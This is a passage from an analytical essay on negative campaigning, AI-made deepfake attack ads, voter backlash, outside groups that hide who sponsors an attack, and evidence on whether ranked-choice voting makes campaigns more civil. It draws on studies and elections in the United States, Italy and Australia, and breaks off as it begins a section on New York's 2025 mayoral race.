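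Attacking everyone helps only if the attacker loses less standing than each target does, so the result depends on how backlash grows with each added attack. If B's two attacks together lower its own valence by 2 instead of 1, all three parties are back at 100 votes. If they lower it by 3, B falls to 90 and the others rise to 105. Landi lost more than twice as many points as Baldi in the three-way race, and a candidate who provokes that much backlash would do even worse by attacking Vanni as well.

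An Italian experiment from 2020 shows how hard it is to attack every rival at once. *The Populist Dynamic* (Galasso, Morelli and colleagues, 2024) studies a referendum on cutting the number of members of parliament. The researchers placed two 30-second videos from a committee of Democrats, a traditional centre-left party, on websites seen by people in 200 small towns. One video disputed the case for the cut. The other attacked politicians from the two parties that had proposed it, the Five Star Movement and the League. The attack video lowered the "yes" vote by 1.6 points of the electorate, mainly because people stayed at home.

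At the national election two years later, the towns that had received the videos gave less support to the two parties behind the cut and to the traditional parties. Brothers of Italy, a rising populist party that neither video had attacked, gained support instead. The researchers think that the videos caused a lasting loss of trust in politics, and that a newer party benefited. The result is only loosely comparable with the effect of an attack in an election campaign, because the videos concerned a referendum and two years of other politics had passed.

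The campaign spent €5,000 on making the videos and €30,000 on getting people to see them, so free AI production would have saved a seventh of the total. A party with nine rivals might therefore not be able to afford to show attacks on all of them, and any rival it left out could gain the votes the others lost.

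## Backlash against the attacker, and sponsors who avoid it

Spillover requires a third candidate, but voters can punish an attacker in any race where they know who is attacking. In the invented town of Castelgufo, the attacker, Landi, lost more than twice as many points to this backlash as his target lost. Most other research suggests a smaller penalty. Candidates face it only if voters connect them with the attack, and AI makes that connection easier to hide.

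### How much attackers usually lose

The fullest review of the evidence is *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007), which combined 294 findings from 111 studies. Each finding compared negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. Because the studies used different scales, the review converted every result into standard deviations. It also gave larger studies more weight and corrected for imprecise measurement.

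| Outcome | Findings | Average effect (+ helps the attacker) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the message | 21 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Liking for the target | 31 | +0.14 | Barely |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | Yes |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 | No |

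If ratings of a candidate on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average attack would lower the target's rating by 3.5 points and the attacker's by about 5. The attacker's rating fell in 33 of the 40 findings. But the averages for targets and attackers come largely from different studies, so the difference between them may be unreliable. Only ten studies measured that difference directly. Three found a clear advantage for the attacker, six found little difference and one found a very large loss for the attacker.

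The results for votes are just as mixed. Of the 43 findings, 12 favoured the attacker, but only five by an appreciable margin, and five others went against the attacker by about as much. Because an average near zero could hide attacks that worked and attacks that failed, Lau and colleagues compared different numbers of ads, written and video ads, real and invented candidates, attackers from different parties, and challengers and incumbents. None of these consistently changed the effect on votes. In the raw results, though, both candidates' ratings moved less when the candidates were real, which is another reason not to expect losses like Landi's in an actual election.

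Campaign professionals tend to remember the attacks that worked. The consultants who made the famous Swift Boat ads against John Kerry in 2004 also made an ad for the 2005 New Jersey governor's race in which the Democratic candidate's ex-wife criticised him. According to Lau and colleagues, that ad backfired on the Republican and helped turn a close race into an easy Democratic win.

More recent research still does not show that the average attack works. The Polarization Research Lab cites studies in which attacks lowered support for the target only at certain points in a campaign and only among the minority of voters who tolerate negativity. The effect on vote choice in these studies soon faded. The lab also cites evidence that fact-checking works against attacks that use misinformation.

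Backlash depends on an attack's content and tone. In the British leaflet experiment, only personal attacks lowered respondents' opinion of the attacker. Fair criticism on a relevant subject tends to hurt only the opponent, while strident criticism on an irrelevant one lowers opinion of both candidates. A deepfake showing an opponent in a dress or in another person's bed is personal, often irrelevant and usually uncivil, so it resembles the kind of attack that hurt its sponsor most in studies that did not involve AI.

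### Does using AI add to the penalty?

Voters say they dislike deceptive AI, but the best evidence so far suggests that they don't punish the party responsible. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans in the spring and summer of 2024.

In the first, 1,199 people judged short descriptions of how campaigns use AI. Of those who rated deepfakes that attack an opponent, 68% saw them as a violation of campaign norms and 72% found them worrying. For using AI to allocate a campaign's resources, the figures were 48% and 50%. People therefore disapprove strongly of deepfakes, but they are also uneasy about AI in politics in general.

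Jungherr and colleagues then tested whether this disapproval reduces support for a party. They told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by candidates of one party or the other, while a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own side saw a greater violation of norms than the control group did, but they rated their party no lower. Independents did not lower their ratings of either party. Equivalence tests, which help distinguish an effect too small to matter from one the study failed to detect, ruled out any substantial shift in party ratings in all three groups.

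Reading about AI deception did change people's views on regulation. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about it supported a complete halt to AI development, compared with 29% of the control group. A deepfake may therefore hurt AI companies and campaigns that use AI honestly, but not the party that made it.

These experiments may understate the penalty. Participants read a few sentences and never saw a deepfake. They also rated whole parties, and most Americans made up their minds about the parties long ago. Jungherr and colleagues add that reactions could differ in countries that are less polarised or have many parties. A Republican who disapproves of their party's deepfake can turn only to the Democrats, whereas a voter with several acceptable parties can switch easily.

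#### What happens when the ad carries a label

An experiment with unknown candidates did find a penalty. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that in 2024 Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people online ads for invented candidates in county elections. Some ads carried the label Michigan requires, which says the video has been manipulated and depicts speech or conduct that never occurred. Others carried Florida's label, which says the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI. The rest had no label.

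Brennen described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Without a label, people who saw an attack ad rated the attacker and the target about equally trustworthy and appealing. A label significantly lowered ratings of the attacker but did not improve ratings of the target, which his team had not predicted.

The labels had small effects, partly because many viewers never noticed them. Unexpectedly, people marked down candidates of their own party and candidates with no party, but not candidates of the opposing party. Brennen thinks opinions of opposing candidates were already too low to fall much further. He thinks labels therefore matter slightly more than the size of the effects suggests, because much of what political ads achieve is getting a candidate's own side to donate and turn out.

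The two sets of results are consistent if the penalty depends on how settled people's opinions are. Participants in the New York experiment had not heard of the candidates, whereas those in Jungherr and colleagues' experiments knew the Democrats and Republicans. If so, using AI should hurt an attacker most in primaries, local races and nonpartisan elections, where voters know little about the candidates and can change their minds without leaving their party.

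Later tests mostly measured instead whether a label makes the message less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies and found that labelling the messages as AI-made did not make them less persuasive. The messages argued for a policy and did not include a rival candidate or a faked face.

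The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, reached the opposite conclusion about videos. Its researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers trusted the message less when they saw a disclaimer, even on ads that contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. They also paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, as FiftyPlusOne reports. The association's members make political ads and must carry the disclaimers, so they have an interest in the finding. Still, it agrees with the New York result on one point, that labeling AI honestly hurts the campaign that does it.

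A campaign that doesn't label its AI content may face no penalty. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports that detection tools flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images from American candidates' campaign materials as AI-made, and that almost none of this material was labeled as such. Challengers used more AI than incumbents. Disapproval among political consultants doesn't seem to restrain undisclosed use much. In a survey by the consultants' association, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI without telling the public, yet most of the AI ads the Wesleyan researchers found in the midterms carried no disclaimer.

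### Letting an outside group take the blame

Even a large backlash doesn't hurt a candidate if voters blame someone else. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, tested this in three experiments. Participants saw the same attack ad, sponsored by a candidate, a party or an independent group. Candidates did better when a party sponsored the attack than when they did so themselves, and better still when a group did. The most likely reason is that many voters don't connect the candidate with the group's ad.

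In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) tested how voters respond when they learn who funds a group's ad. They showed people an ad from a fictional campaign and attributed it to either the candidate or a group. Some participants also learned about the group's donors, either from a disclaimer in the ad or from a news report. The ad was more effective when it came from an unknown group than when it came from the candidate. That advantage disappeared once people knew who the donors were, whether the money came from a few large donors or many small ones.

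Based on the averages from the 2007 review, an attack would stop improving a candidate's standing relative to the target once roughly two-thirds of voters blamed that candidate for it. This estimate assumes that the attack lowers the target's standing by 0.14 standard deviations, and lowers the attacking candidate's standing by 0.21 among voters who blame that candidate and not at all among the rest.

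| Share of voters who blame the candidate | Candidate's loss | Change relative to the target | Change relative to an uninvolved third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Two thirds | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| One third | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Nobody | 0 | +0.14 | 0 |

When an outside group attacks a candidate's opponent, the candidate gains ground on that opponent if fewer than two thirds of voters blame the candidate for the attack. Any blame leaves the candidate worse off against an uninvolved third candidate. An outside group therefore needs to hide its connection to the candidate completely in a race with a strong third candidate, but not in a two-candidate race. The two-thirds figure is only a guide, because the calculation treats liking a candidate as equivalent to voting for them and takes its two averages from different studies.

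Rules that make candidates take responsibility for their attacks may also shift those attacks to other sponsors. American law requires candidates for federal office to appear in their own ads and say that they approve the message. Lau and colleagues suggest that this may have made candidates' ads less negative and moved the attacks to parties and independent groups. Between 2004 and 2006, the share of negative ads from the parties' congressional campaign committees rose from 1% to 83% for the Democrats and from 46% to 89% for the Republicans. However, Lau and colleagues knew of no solid evidence on whether campaigns as a whole had become more negative.

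### Kentucky's 4th district, 2026

The May 2026 Republican primary in northern Kentucky had most of these features. Thomas Massie, the incumbent congressman, who often broke with President Trump, faced Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL whom Trump had endorsed. By 11 May, ad spending had reached $25.6 million, a record for a House primary, according to Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026).

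Much of the money came from super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they stay independent of the candidates. Gallrein's campaign spent $1.3 million of the $14.3 million supporting him, or about 9%. Massie's campaign spent $5.6 million of the $10.7 million supporting him, slightly more than half.

Outside groups on both sides of the Massie–Gallrein primary ran deepfakes. A super PAC called MAGA KY showed a fake Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, as they checked into a hotel. The ad opened with a caption claiming he had been "caught in a throuple", and white text at the bottom labeled it satirical and disclosed the use of AI. About a month earlier, Kentucky 4th PAC, which supported Massie, had shown a fake Gallrein running away from a Trump rally and then from a battlefield. That ad had no apparent AI notice, according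 to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

Each side tried to blame the opposing candidate for the other group's ad. A retired colonel whose statement Gallrein's spokesperson circulated accused "Mr. Massie and his Democrat backers" of creating the battlefield video. Massie said the hotel ad was so ridiculous it could backfire, but that older voters might believe it. A 2025 Kentucky law lets a candidate sue for an injunction if a deepfake lacks a clear and conspicuous AI notice, so Gallrein may have had a case against Kentucky 4th PAC. But neither candidate could withdraw an ad that a group had paid for. A candidate embarrassed by such an ad can truthfully say so and still keep any votes it wins.

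Researchers who study ageing and deception thought Massie was right to worry about older voters. Natalie Ebner of the University of Florida told The Washington Times (2026) that deepfakes can look "more real than real material" and are easy for an ageing brain to process. Her colleague Didem Pehlivanoglu added that repetition makes a clip seem more genuine. Viewers who think the hotel footage is real won't be angry that it was faked, so a more convincing fake provokes less backlash.

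#### Who paid for the fake Gallrein?

Voters couldn't have known this before the election. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, gave the dates in two complaints to the Federal Election Commission. Kentucky 4th PAC registered on 16 March and reported no income or spending through the end of that month. Another report was due by 7 May, 12 days before the vote, but the PAC filed it on 3 June, two weeks after the vote and two days after the first complaint.

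According to Campaign Legal Center's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026), the late report named a single donor, Tamarack Aspen, Inc., which had given $3,500,750 in April. The company was set up in Delaware three days before the PAC registered. Its address was a shipping centre in Dallas, and it had no website or known activities. The complaint alleges that it was a straw donor, used to hide the real donors' names. The PAC served a single election, and by 10 June it had spent all of the $6,728,250 it had raised (Kentucky 4th PAC, 2026).

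NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, reported in May that for more than a year the commission had lacked the four commissioners it needs to open investigations or impose penalties, and that it had hundreds of cases waiting. If Ridout and colleagues are right that a group loses its advantage when people know its donors, a report listing them that arrives after the vote leaves that advantage in place.

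The donors opposing Massie were public, and his allies used their names. MAGA KY drew most of its money from a few billionaires, including the investor Paul Singer. Another pro-Massie group, Hold The Line PAC, ran an ad that placed Singer, who is Jewish, in front of a rainbow Star of David and claimed that an "LGBTQ mafia" had bought Gallrein. Disclosure let voters connect the attacks on Massie with a donor, but the group used that information to make another personal attack, this time on the donor. Massie's campaign did not answer Axios' questions about the ad.

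Gallrein won. The Associated Press' *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary* (2026) treats the primary as a sign of Trump's hold on Republican voters and as one of several that year in which his candidate beat a Republican who had angered him. Nobody measured the effect of either deepfake, so the result can't show whether the hotel ad worked or caused a backlash. Any voters whom MAGA KY's ad offended may have been outnumbered by those who followed Trump. The primary does show that outside groups on both sides thought deepfakes were worth making.

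### Supporters, anonymous accounts and foreign governments

A super PAC at least has to register, but AI now lets people with no organisation make attacks that look professional. David Martin, a co-founder of the ad-technology firm Adwave, told The Washington Times that a television spot that once cost $10,000 to $15,000 to make can now cost as little as $50.

Fans of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, made many of the AI videos that brought his campaign national attention. One cast him as a Batman-like hero and the mayor, Karen Bass, as a villain resembling the Joker. Pratt shared many of these videos on his own pages. This arrangement helps a candidate because supporters produce dozens of clips at their own expense, and the candidate can wait to see which ones people enjoy and share only those. If a clip causes offence, the candidate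 can say a fan made it. But a candidate who shares a clip takes on some responsibility for it, and a rival can point to the post.

Jungherr and colleagues think supporters' videos may matter more than parties' open use of AI, and they note that it will be hard to tell how close a video's maker is to a campaign. They didn't test whom voters blame for such videos. Dowling and Wichowsky's results suggest that voters would seldom blame the candidate, since many don't even when a well-funded group is behind an ad.

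Anonymous accounts remove the remaining clues to who sponsored an attack, but they may also be less persuasive. The unknown groups in Ridout and colleagues' experiment had names, and a viewer may give more credit to an official-sounding group than to an account with a cartoon for a profile picture. Anonymous sponsors can also be identified, as when investigators found the consultant behind the cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire. But the sponsor of an attack in the last days of a campaign only needs to stay unidentified until the polls close.

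Foreign governments have even less to fear from voters, because they aren't on the ballot. If a foreign government's role comes out, the backlash falls on the candidate it favoured. That may still deter a government that badly wants one candidate to win, but not one that mainly wants to make the campaign uglier. Before the 2024 American election, intelligence officials warned that foreign influence operations would use AI, according to Brookings' *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* (2025). Foreign donors can also work through domestic groups, and Campaign Legal Center notes that straw donors have been used to get around the American ban on foreign contributions.

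### Which attackers backlash can deter

An electoral rule that works through backlash can deter an attacker only if voters can identify the attacker and the attacker needs votes from other candidates' supporters. AI mainly weakens the first condition, by making attackers harder to identify.

| Attacker | Will voters blame a candidate? | Does that candidate need rivals' supporters? | Deterrent effect |
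|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who needs transfers or second-round votes | Yes | Yes | Strongest |
| Candidate in a two-way plurality race | Yes | Only undecided voters and those who might switch | Moderate |
| Candidate with no chance of winning | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Outside group | Only those who connect the two | Depends on the rule | Weak |
| Anonymous supporter | Rarely | Depends on the rule | Very weak |
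| Foreign government that wants disorder | Only if exposed | It doesn't care | None |

No single study has compared all these attackers, so the table's entries rest on the experiments and models above. Outside groups could move up the table if voters learned in time who paid for their ads. A candidate who needed a rival's supporters would then have a reason to discourage friendly groups from attacking, at least through public appeals, since American law bars candidates and these groups from coordinating their spending.

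When a rule makes backlash more damaging to a candidate, it also gives opponents more reason to fake an attack in that candidate's name. In the example with 100 ballots, Brook lost the ranked-choice count to Avery once five of Clark's supporters took offence at an attack and changed their second choice. The result would be the same if they wrongly believed Brook had made the attack. Somebody who wanted Avery to win could make a crude deepfake of Clark, put Brook's name on it and release it the night before the vote. Under plurality, the same forgery could help Avery only by reducing Brook's first choices, and Avery was already ahead.

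## Ranked-choice and two-round elections

Backlash against attacks should worry candidates most when they will later need a rival's supporters. Ranked-choice and two-round elections put more candidates in that position than plurality does, and reformers have promised more civil campaigns as a result. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) lists more civil campaigns and less polarised rhetoric among the apparent benefits of ranked-choice voting in the few American places that use it. Roper recalls in *Despite critiques, ranked-choice voting is better than the alternatives* that less "political mudslinging" was a selling point when Minneapolis voted on the system in 2006. Researchers have tested this claim mainly in American city elections, and did not measure the effects of AI-made attacks.

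### Whose supporters an attacker can't afford to offend

The argument that these rules encourage civility rests on cases like the 100-ballot example, where Brook needed the second choices of Clark's supporters and lost by offending five of them.

Brook's need for transfers discourages attacks on Clark much more than attacks on Avery. If Avery survives to the final count, the second choices of Avery's supporters are never counted. Attacking Avery therefore loses Brook transfers only if Clark's supporters like Avery or dislike attacks in general. When the final two candidates are easy to predict, they have nearly the same reasons to attack each other as in a plurality race.

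A candidate close to a majority also has little to fear. Someone with 48% of first choices, against rivals on 32% and 20%, needs just over one in ten of the third candidate's ballots and can win even after annoying most of that candidate's supporters. Many American districts are so lopsided that the front-runner needs no transfers. When Maine first used ranked ballots for Congress, in 2018, the Democrat Chellie Pingree won the state's 1st district with 58.8% of first choices, according to New America's *Candidates and Campaigns*, a review of research on ranked-choice voting.

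Voters who rank only one candidate also weaken the incentive, because their ballots can't transfer. FairVote's *Data on RCV* reports that a median of 68% of voters rank more than one candidate in American ranked-choice elections, so about a third rank only one in a typical race. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, so it has no reason to exaggerate that share. It is large enough to change the result in the earlier race between A, B and C. After attacking A, B led by 38 to 34, with C on 28, but lost the final count because only 40% of C's supporters still preferred B. If 32% of C's supporters had ranked nobody else and the rest had split the same way, B would have won by 45.6 to 45.4 despite the offence.

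#### Alliances that attack everyone else

Ranking also makes it easier for candidates to attack together. Denise Munro Robb studied the campaign mail of San Francisco candidates between 2002 and 2008 and found a new kind of leaflet, the "team ad", in which a candidate asked for first place and recommended others for the lower rankings. Kropf (2021), in *Using Campaign Communications to Analyze Civility in Ranked Choice Voting Elections*, reports that campaigning became much less negative overall, but that the teams also mounted a few coordinated attacks.

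Such teams partly solve the free-rider problem, because the reward for sharing the work no longer depends on a promise that the winner can break. If either the attacker or the ally is eliminated, the other receives many of that candidate's ballots.

Allied candidates seem able to win more of each other's transferred votes. Andrew Yang and Kathryn Garcia campaigned together in New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, and FairVote's *Impact of Cross-Endorsements in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* reports that Garcia's share of the ballots transferred from Yang was 11 points higher than polls had suggested. Polls of second choices are rough, so the true effect could be smaller. Garcia still narrowly lost to Eric Adams.

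The 2025 Minneapolis mayoral election shows the limits of alliances between candidates. Three challengers, Omar Fateh, DeWayne Davis and Jazz Hampton, asked their supporters to rank all three and leave out the incumbent, Jacob Frey. Frey led Fateh by about 42% to 32% on first choices, and Davis and Hampton had roughly 24% between them. When officials transferred their ballots, Fateh gained about 13 points and Frey about 8, so a large minority of Davis and Hampton's supporters had ignored the advice. Frey won by a little over 8,300 votes out of 147,000, according to American Experiment's *Ranked choice voting and socialism and big money oh my* (2026).

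### When ranking rewards a narrow campaign

The economists' version of the civility argument is that candidates who want second-choice votes will appeal to the whole electorate instead of rousing their own supporters. In *Politics Transformed?*, Buisseret and Prato (2022) use a model to work out when this is true. Candidates in the model choose between two kinds of platform and cannot attack each other, so the results apply to attack campaigning only to the extent that attacks are part of campaigns aimed at a candidate's own supporters.

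Candidates A and B share the support of a majority of voters, but C has the largest bloc. A has more core supporters than B, and moderates could support either. A and B can each court the moderates or their own core supporters, and whichever group a candidate courts turns out in larger numbers. Voters rank only candidates they like enough.

Under plurality, A has to overtake C, which takes the moderates' first choices as well as A's own core vote. A therefore courts the moderates whenever they outnumber A's core supporters. Under ranked-choice voting, A first has to finish ahead of B, and can then overtake C with B's transfers. Rearranged, the condition under which A gives up on the moderates is

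α·F(θ) > β·F(θ − 1) + (1 − α − β)·F(0).

Here α and β are the shares of the majority who are core supporters of A and of B. F(θ) is the turnout of core supporters when their candidate courts them, F(θ − 1) is their turnout when the candidate courts moderates instead, and F(0) is the turnout of moderates who are indifferent between A and B. A ignores the moderates if A's core supporters, when courted, can outvote B's core supporters and the moderates combined.

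Suppose A has 44 core supporters, B has 10, C has 74, and there are 46 moderates. Core supporters turn out at 70% when their candidate courts them and at 65% otherwise. C's supporters turn out at 70%. Half of the moderates vote, leaning very slightly towards B, who is courting them.

| | A courts the moderates | A rouses its core supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A's first choices | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| B's first choices | 29.5 | 29.5 |
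| C's first choices | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Eliminated | A | B |
| Final count | C beats B, 51.8 to 40.5 | A beats C, 53.5 to 51.8 |

A stays ahead of B by ignoring the moderates, then collects the second choices of 45% of the moderates and 20% of B's core supporters. Under plurality, A would court the moderates instead, because they outnumber core supporters 46 to 44. In this race, the chance of winning second choices makes A's campaign narrower.

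Buisseret and Prato find that this reversal becomes more likely as A's advantage over B grows, as core supporters become more loyal, and as voters in general become less engaged. B, the weaker candidate, always has at least as much reason to court moderates under ranked-choice voting as under plurality, and often has more. Their later version, *Politics Transformed?* (2023), states the main result more strongly, saying that the opportunity to win second choices can itself push a candidate towards a targeted campaign. Their *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting* (2023) adds that ranking can raise the chances of a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head. According to *Politics transformed?*, a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Buisseret, the usual prediction reverses where there are divisions by party, ethnicity, geography or culture.

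Models differ on whether ranked-choice voting encourages narrow campaigns. *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* simulates candidates who shift position to win as many votes as possible in ethnically divided societies, and finds that ranking may pull them closer together than plurality does. In Buisseret and Prato's model, core supporters can stay home when their candidate neglects them, which makes a narrow campaign worthwhile. How well the models apply to a real electorate therefore depends partly on how readily loyal voters abstain. Because party loyalties are strong in American general elections, those elections come closer to the conditions for a narrow campaign than nonpartisan city elections do, but most of the evidence on civility comes from the cities.

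### What voters, tweets and debates show

The best-known finding in favour of ranked-choice voting comes from a voter survey. After the local elections of November 2013, Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey surveyed about 1,200 likely voters in three cities with ranked ballots (Minneapolis, St. Paul and Cambridge, Massachusetts) and about 1,200 in seven similar plurality cities. New America reports that voters in the ranked cities were nearly twice as likely to call the local campaign "a lot less negative" than other recent contests. Voters in the plurality cities were twice as likely to say that candidates criticised each other some or most of the time.

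In a separate survey of 200 candidates, 29% of those in ranked-choice cities said opponents had portrayed them negatively, compared with 40% elsewhere. When researchers repeated the voter survey in 11 Californian cities in 2014, the results still favored the ranked-choice cities, but by a smaller margin.

These surveys measure impressions, and Donovan and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe what candidates had done. The cities also differed in the number of candidates. According to Kropf, who studied the same elections, 35 people ran for mayor of Minneapolis, whereas Boston, Tulsa and Seattle had each narrowed the field to two by the final vote. The ranked cities may have had gentler campaigns because they had more candidates, since American primaries with larger fields were also gentler. The reform could have attracted the extra candidates, as the number of council candidates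 in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013. But if the larger field made the campaigns gentler, a ranked election with two serious candidates would bring no improvement.

Kropf analyzed text instead of impressions, using a program that counted positive and negative words from a fixed list in candidates' tweets and local newspaper coverage. For council races, she had to replace some of the original plurality cities with Madison and Spokane because hardly any of their candidates tweeted.

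| Share of all words | Ranked cities | Plurality cities |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral candidates' tweets, positive | 4.75% | 5.44% |
| Mayoral candidates' tweets, negative | 0.80% | 0.50% |
| Council candidates' tweets, positive | 4.76% | 5.29% |
| Council candidates' tweets, negative | 0.74% | 0.63% |
| Newspaper items, positive | 2.72% | 2.49% |
| Newspaper items, negative | 1.08% | 1.37% |

The newspaper coverage is consistent with the claim that ranked-choice voting makes campaigns more civil, but the candidates' own tweets contradict it. Both results are weak evidence. The newspaper items include editorials and readers' letters, which candidates don't write, and the tweets leave out what outside groups said on the candidates' behalf. A program that counts "battle" as negative will also score a promise to battle homelessness as negative. Kropf learned more from reading the tweets than from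 counting their words. In Minneapolis, Betsy Hodges, who won, shared a message from a voter who had ranked her alongside two of her rivals. In Boston, Marty Walsh accused his opponent of having sent anonymous negative mail in an earlier race.

McGinn (2020), in *Voters and Politicians*, a doctoral thesis, analyzes transcripts of mayoral debates and concludes that ranked-choice voting made them more civil, because candidates used more positive words in place of negative or neutral ones. Huet-Vaughn and Hou (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric*, describe his results as generally insignificant. They add that McGinn had only five cities with ranked ballots and did not report whether debates there had been following the same trend as debates elsewhere before the reform. Without that comparison, a city's existing trend toward civility could be mistaken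 for an effect of ranked-choice voting.

### Voter-guide statements in 60 American cities

Huet-Vaughn and Hou designed their study to deal with that problem, and it is the strongest so far. They collected the short statements that candidates for mayor and city council write for official voter guides. Every candidate may submit one, at the same length and in answer to the same prompt, so money doesn't affect who is heard. Nineteen places in the sample had adopted ranked-choice voting by 2023, and the study compared them with neighbouring cities that kept plurality voting. The full collection has 1,898 statements from 295 contested elections in 60 cities between 1999 and 2025. The main analysis excludes primaries, leaving 1,792 statements from 59 cities.

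A language model trained mostly on tweets and online reviews labelled each statement positive or negative. The two economists then compared the change in each adopting city from before to after its first ranked election with the change in cities that never switched. In the four elections before the reform, the two groups had moved in parallel.

After the switch to ranked-choice voting, the share of negative statements fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the first three ranked elections. This was about four fifths of the starting level of 7.8%. The fall was steepest in the first ranked election and more moderate afterwards. A second language model, trained on posts from X, found a higher starting level (10.5%) and a larger fall (8.7 points). Adding the primaries made both estimates of the fall slightly smaller.

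The study is good evidence that the reform changed how candidates write, but not that it changed attack campaigning. The statements that scored highest for annoyance complained about lost farmland, rising property taxes and the size of San Francisco's payroll. The measure would count a gloomy statement as negative even if it wasn't aimed at an opponent, and would miss a hostile leaflet paid for by a candidate whose statement was cheerful. The sample includes Californian cities, and California's election code forbids candidates for nonpartisan local office to mention their opponents in these statements. Voter guides are probably also more polite than other American campaign material. Only about one statement in thirteen was negative before the reform, so the estimate rests on a small number of negative texts.

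The choice of cities may also make the reform look better than it is. Huet-Vaughn and Hou left out cities that adopted ranked ballots and later repealed them, and a city whose campaigns stayed bitter might be more likely to repeal. They also could not obtain voter guides from four other adopters, including Minneapolis and St. Paul. Finally, the economists note that the new ballot could have drawn in more hopeful candidates without persuading anyone to soften their language.

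They assume that candidates soften their language because negativity repels voters, and find that candidates with negative statements won vote shares 7 to 9 points lower. But that figure compares different candidates, so it may partly reflect long shots being more negative than favourites.

In a second part of the study, the researchers tested whether ranking changes how voters feel about a winner they didn't choose. In an online experiment, 750 people each voted in a five-person election for an imaginary governor, some with ranked ballots and some under plurality. The researchers arranged the other four votes so that the participant's favourite always lost. Under ranked voting, the participant's second choice won. The two groups' ratings of the winner differed by 0.026 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error rules out all but small differences. Ranking someone second does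 not by itself make voters like that person more. If ranked ballots do restrain attackers, it will be because of what candidates expect to lose by attacking.

### Maine, where the parties compete

All the studies that found more civility looked at local elections, as New America stresses, and many of those are nonpartisan. Jesse Clark's 2020 working paper on Maine's 2018 congressional elections measured something much closer to attack campaigning. Facebook ads that mentioned the candidates were more negative than those in similar districts elsewhere. Outside groups spent more in Maine overall, with more spending against candidates and less in their favour. But when Clark compared Maine with only the ten most similar districts, the balance of positive and negative spending looked normal.

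His findings are too unstable to show that ranking made the campaign worse, but nothing in them suggests that the campaign improved. In the 2nd district the candidates did need transfers. The Republican, Bruce Poliquin, led Jared Golden by 46.3% to 45.6% on first choices, and two independents took the other 8.1%. Golden won on transfers from the independents' voters. A group that attacked Poliquin risked losing transfers to Golden only if those voters objected to the attacks. Poliquin and Golden, who expected to meet in the final count, had as much reason to fight hard as they would have had under plurality, and so did their allies.

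### Australia: a century of rankings and hard campaigns

Australians have ranked their candidates for the House of Representatives for more than a century, and the law closes some of the gaps that weaken the incentive to be civil in the United States. Voters must number every candidate, so no ballot runs out of rankings. Voting is compulsory, so an offended supporter can't protest by staying home. If needing transfers were enough to make politicians civil, Australian campaigns should be more civil than those in other English-speaking countries.

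Ranked-choice voting has not kept attack campaigning out of Australian elections. On election day in 2016, Labor's Queensland branch sent text messages that appeared to come from Medicare, the public health insurer, and warned that the government was about to privatise it. In 2025 Labor built much of its federal campaign on attacks against the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, under the slogan "He cuts. You pay." It won 94 of the 150 seats with less than 35% of first choices, so most of its winners depended on transfers from voters who had ranked another candidate first.

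Labor's transfers came mainly from the Greens, whose supporters rank Labor well above the Liberals and had no wish to defend Dutton, so attacking him offended hardly anyone whose ballot Labor would later receive. It may also have encouraged Greens voters to put him last. Australian parties campaign for low rankings as openly as for high ones. The Liberals' how-to-vote cards, which suggest a full order of preferences, placed the Greens at the bottom in much of the country. Ranking lets an attacker seek help even from voters who will never rank it first, by asking them to rank the target last.

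Cheap AI tools fit easily into this style. In July 2024, three months before a state election in Queensland that used the same ranked ballot, the opposition posted an AI-made clip of the premier, Steven Miles, dancing, with a caption about rising rents and power bills. The opposition could hope for transfers from voters on the right, who were unlikely to be offended on behalf of Miles, its main opponent. By the 2025 federal campaign, the parties' social media routinely included AI-made images and videos mocking opponents.

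Australia shows that aggressive attacks between the two largest parties can persist for a very long time under ranked ballots, compulsory voting and full rankings. This doesn't prove that ranking is useless, because nobody can say how Australians would campaign under plurality. Attacks on small parties might be harsher, for example.

### New York's two elections for mayor in 2025

New York City's 2025 mayoral race used ranked-choice voting in the Democratic primary in June, where voters could rank up to five candidates, and plurality voting in the general election in November. The same two men were the top two candidates in both elections.

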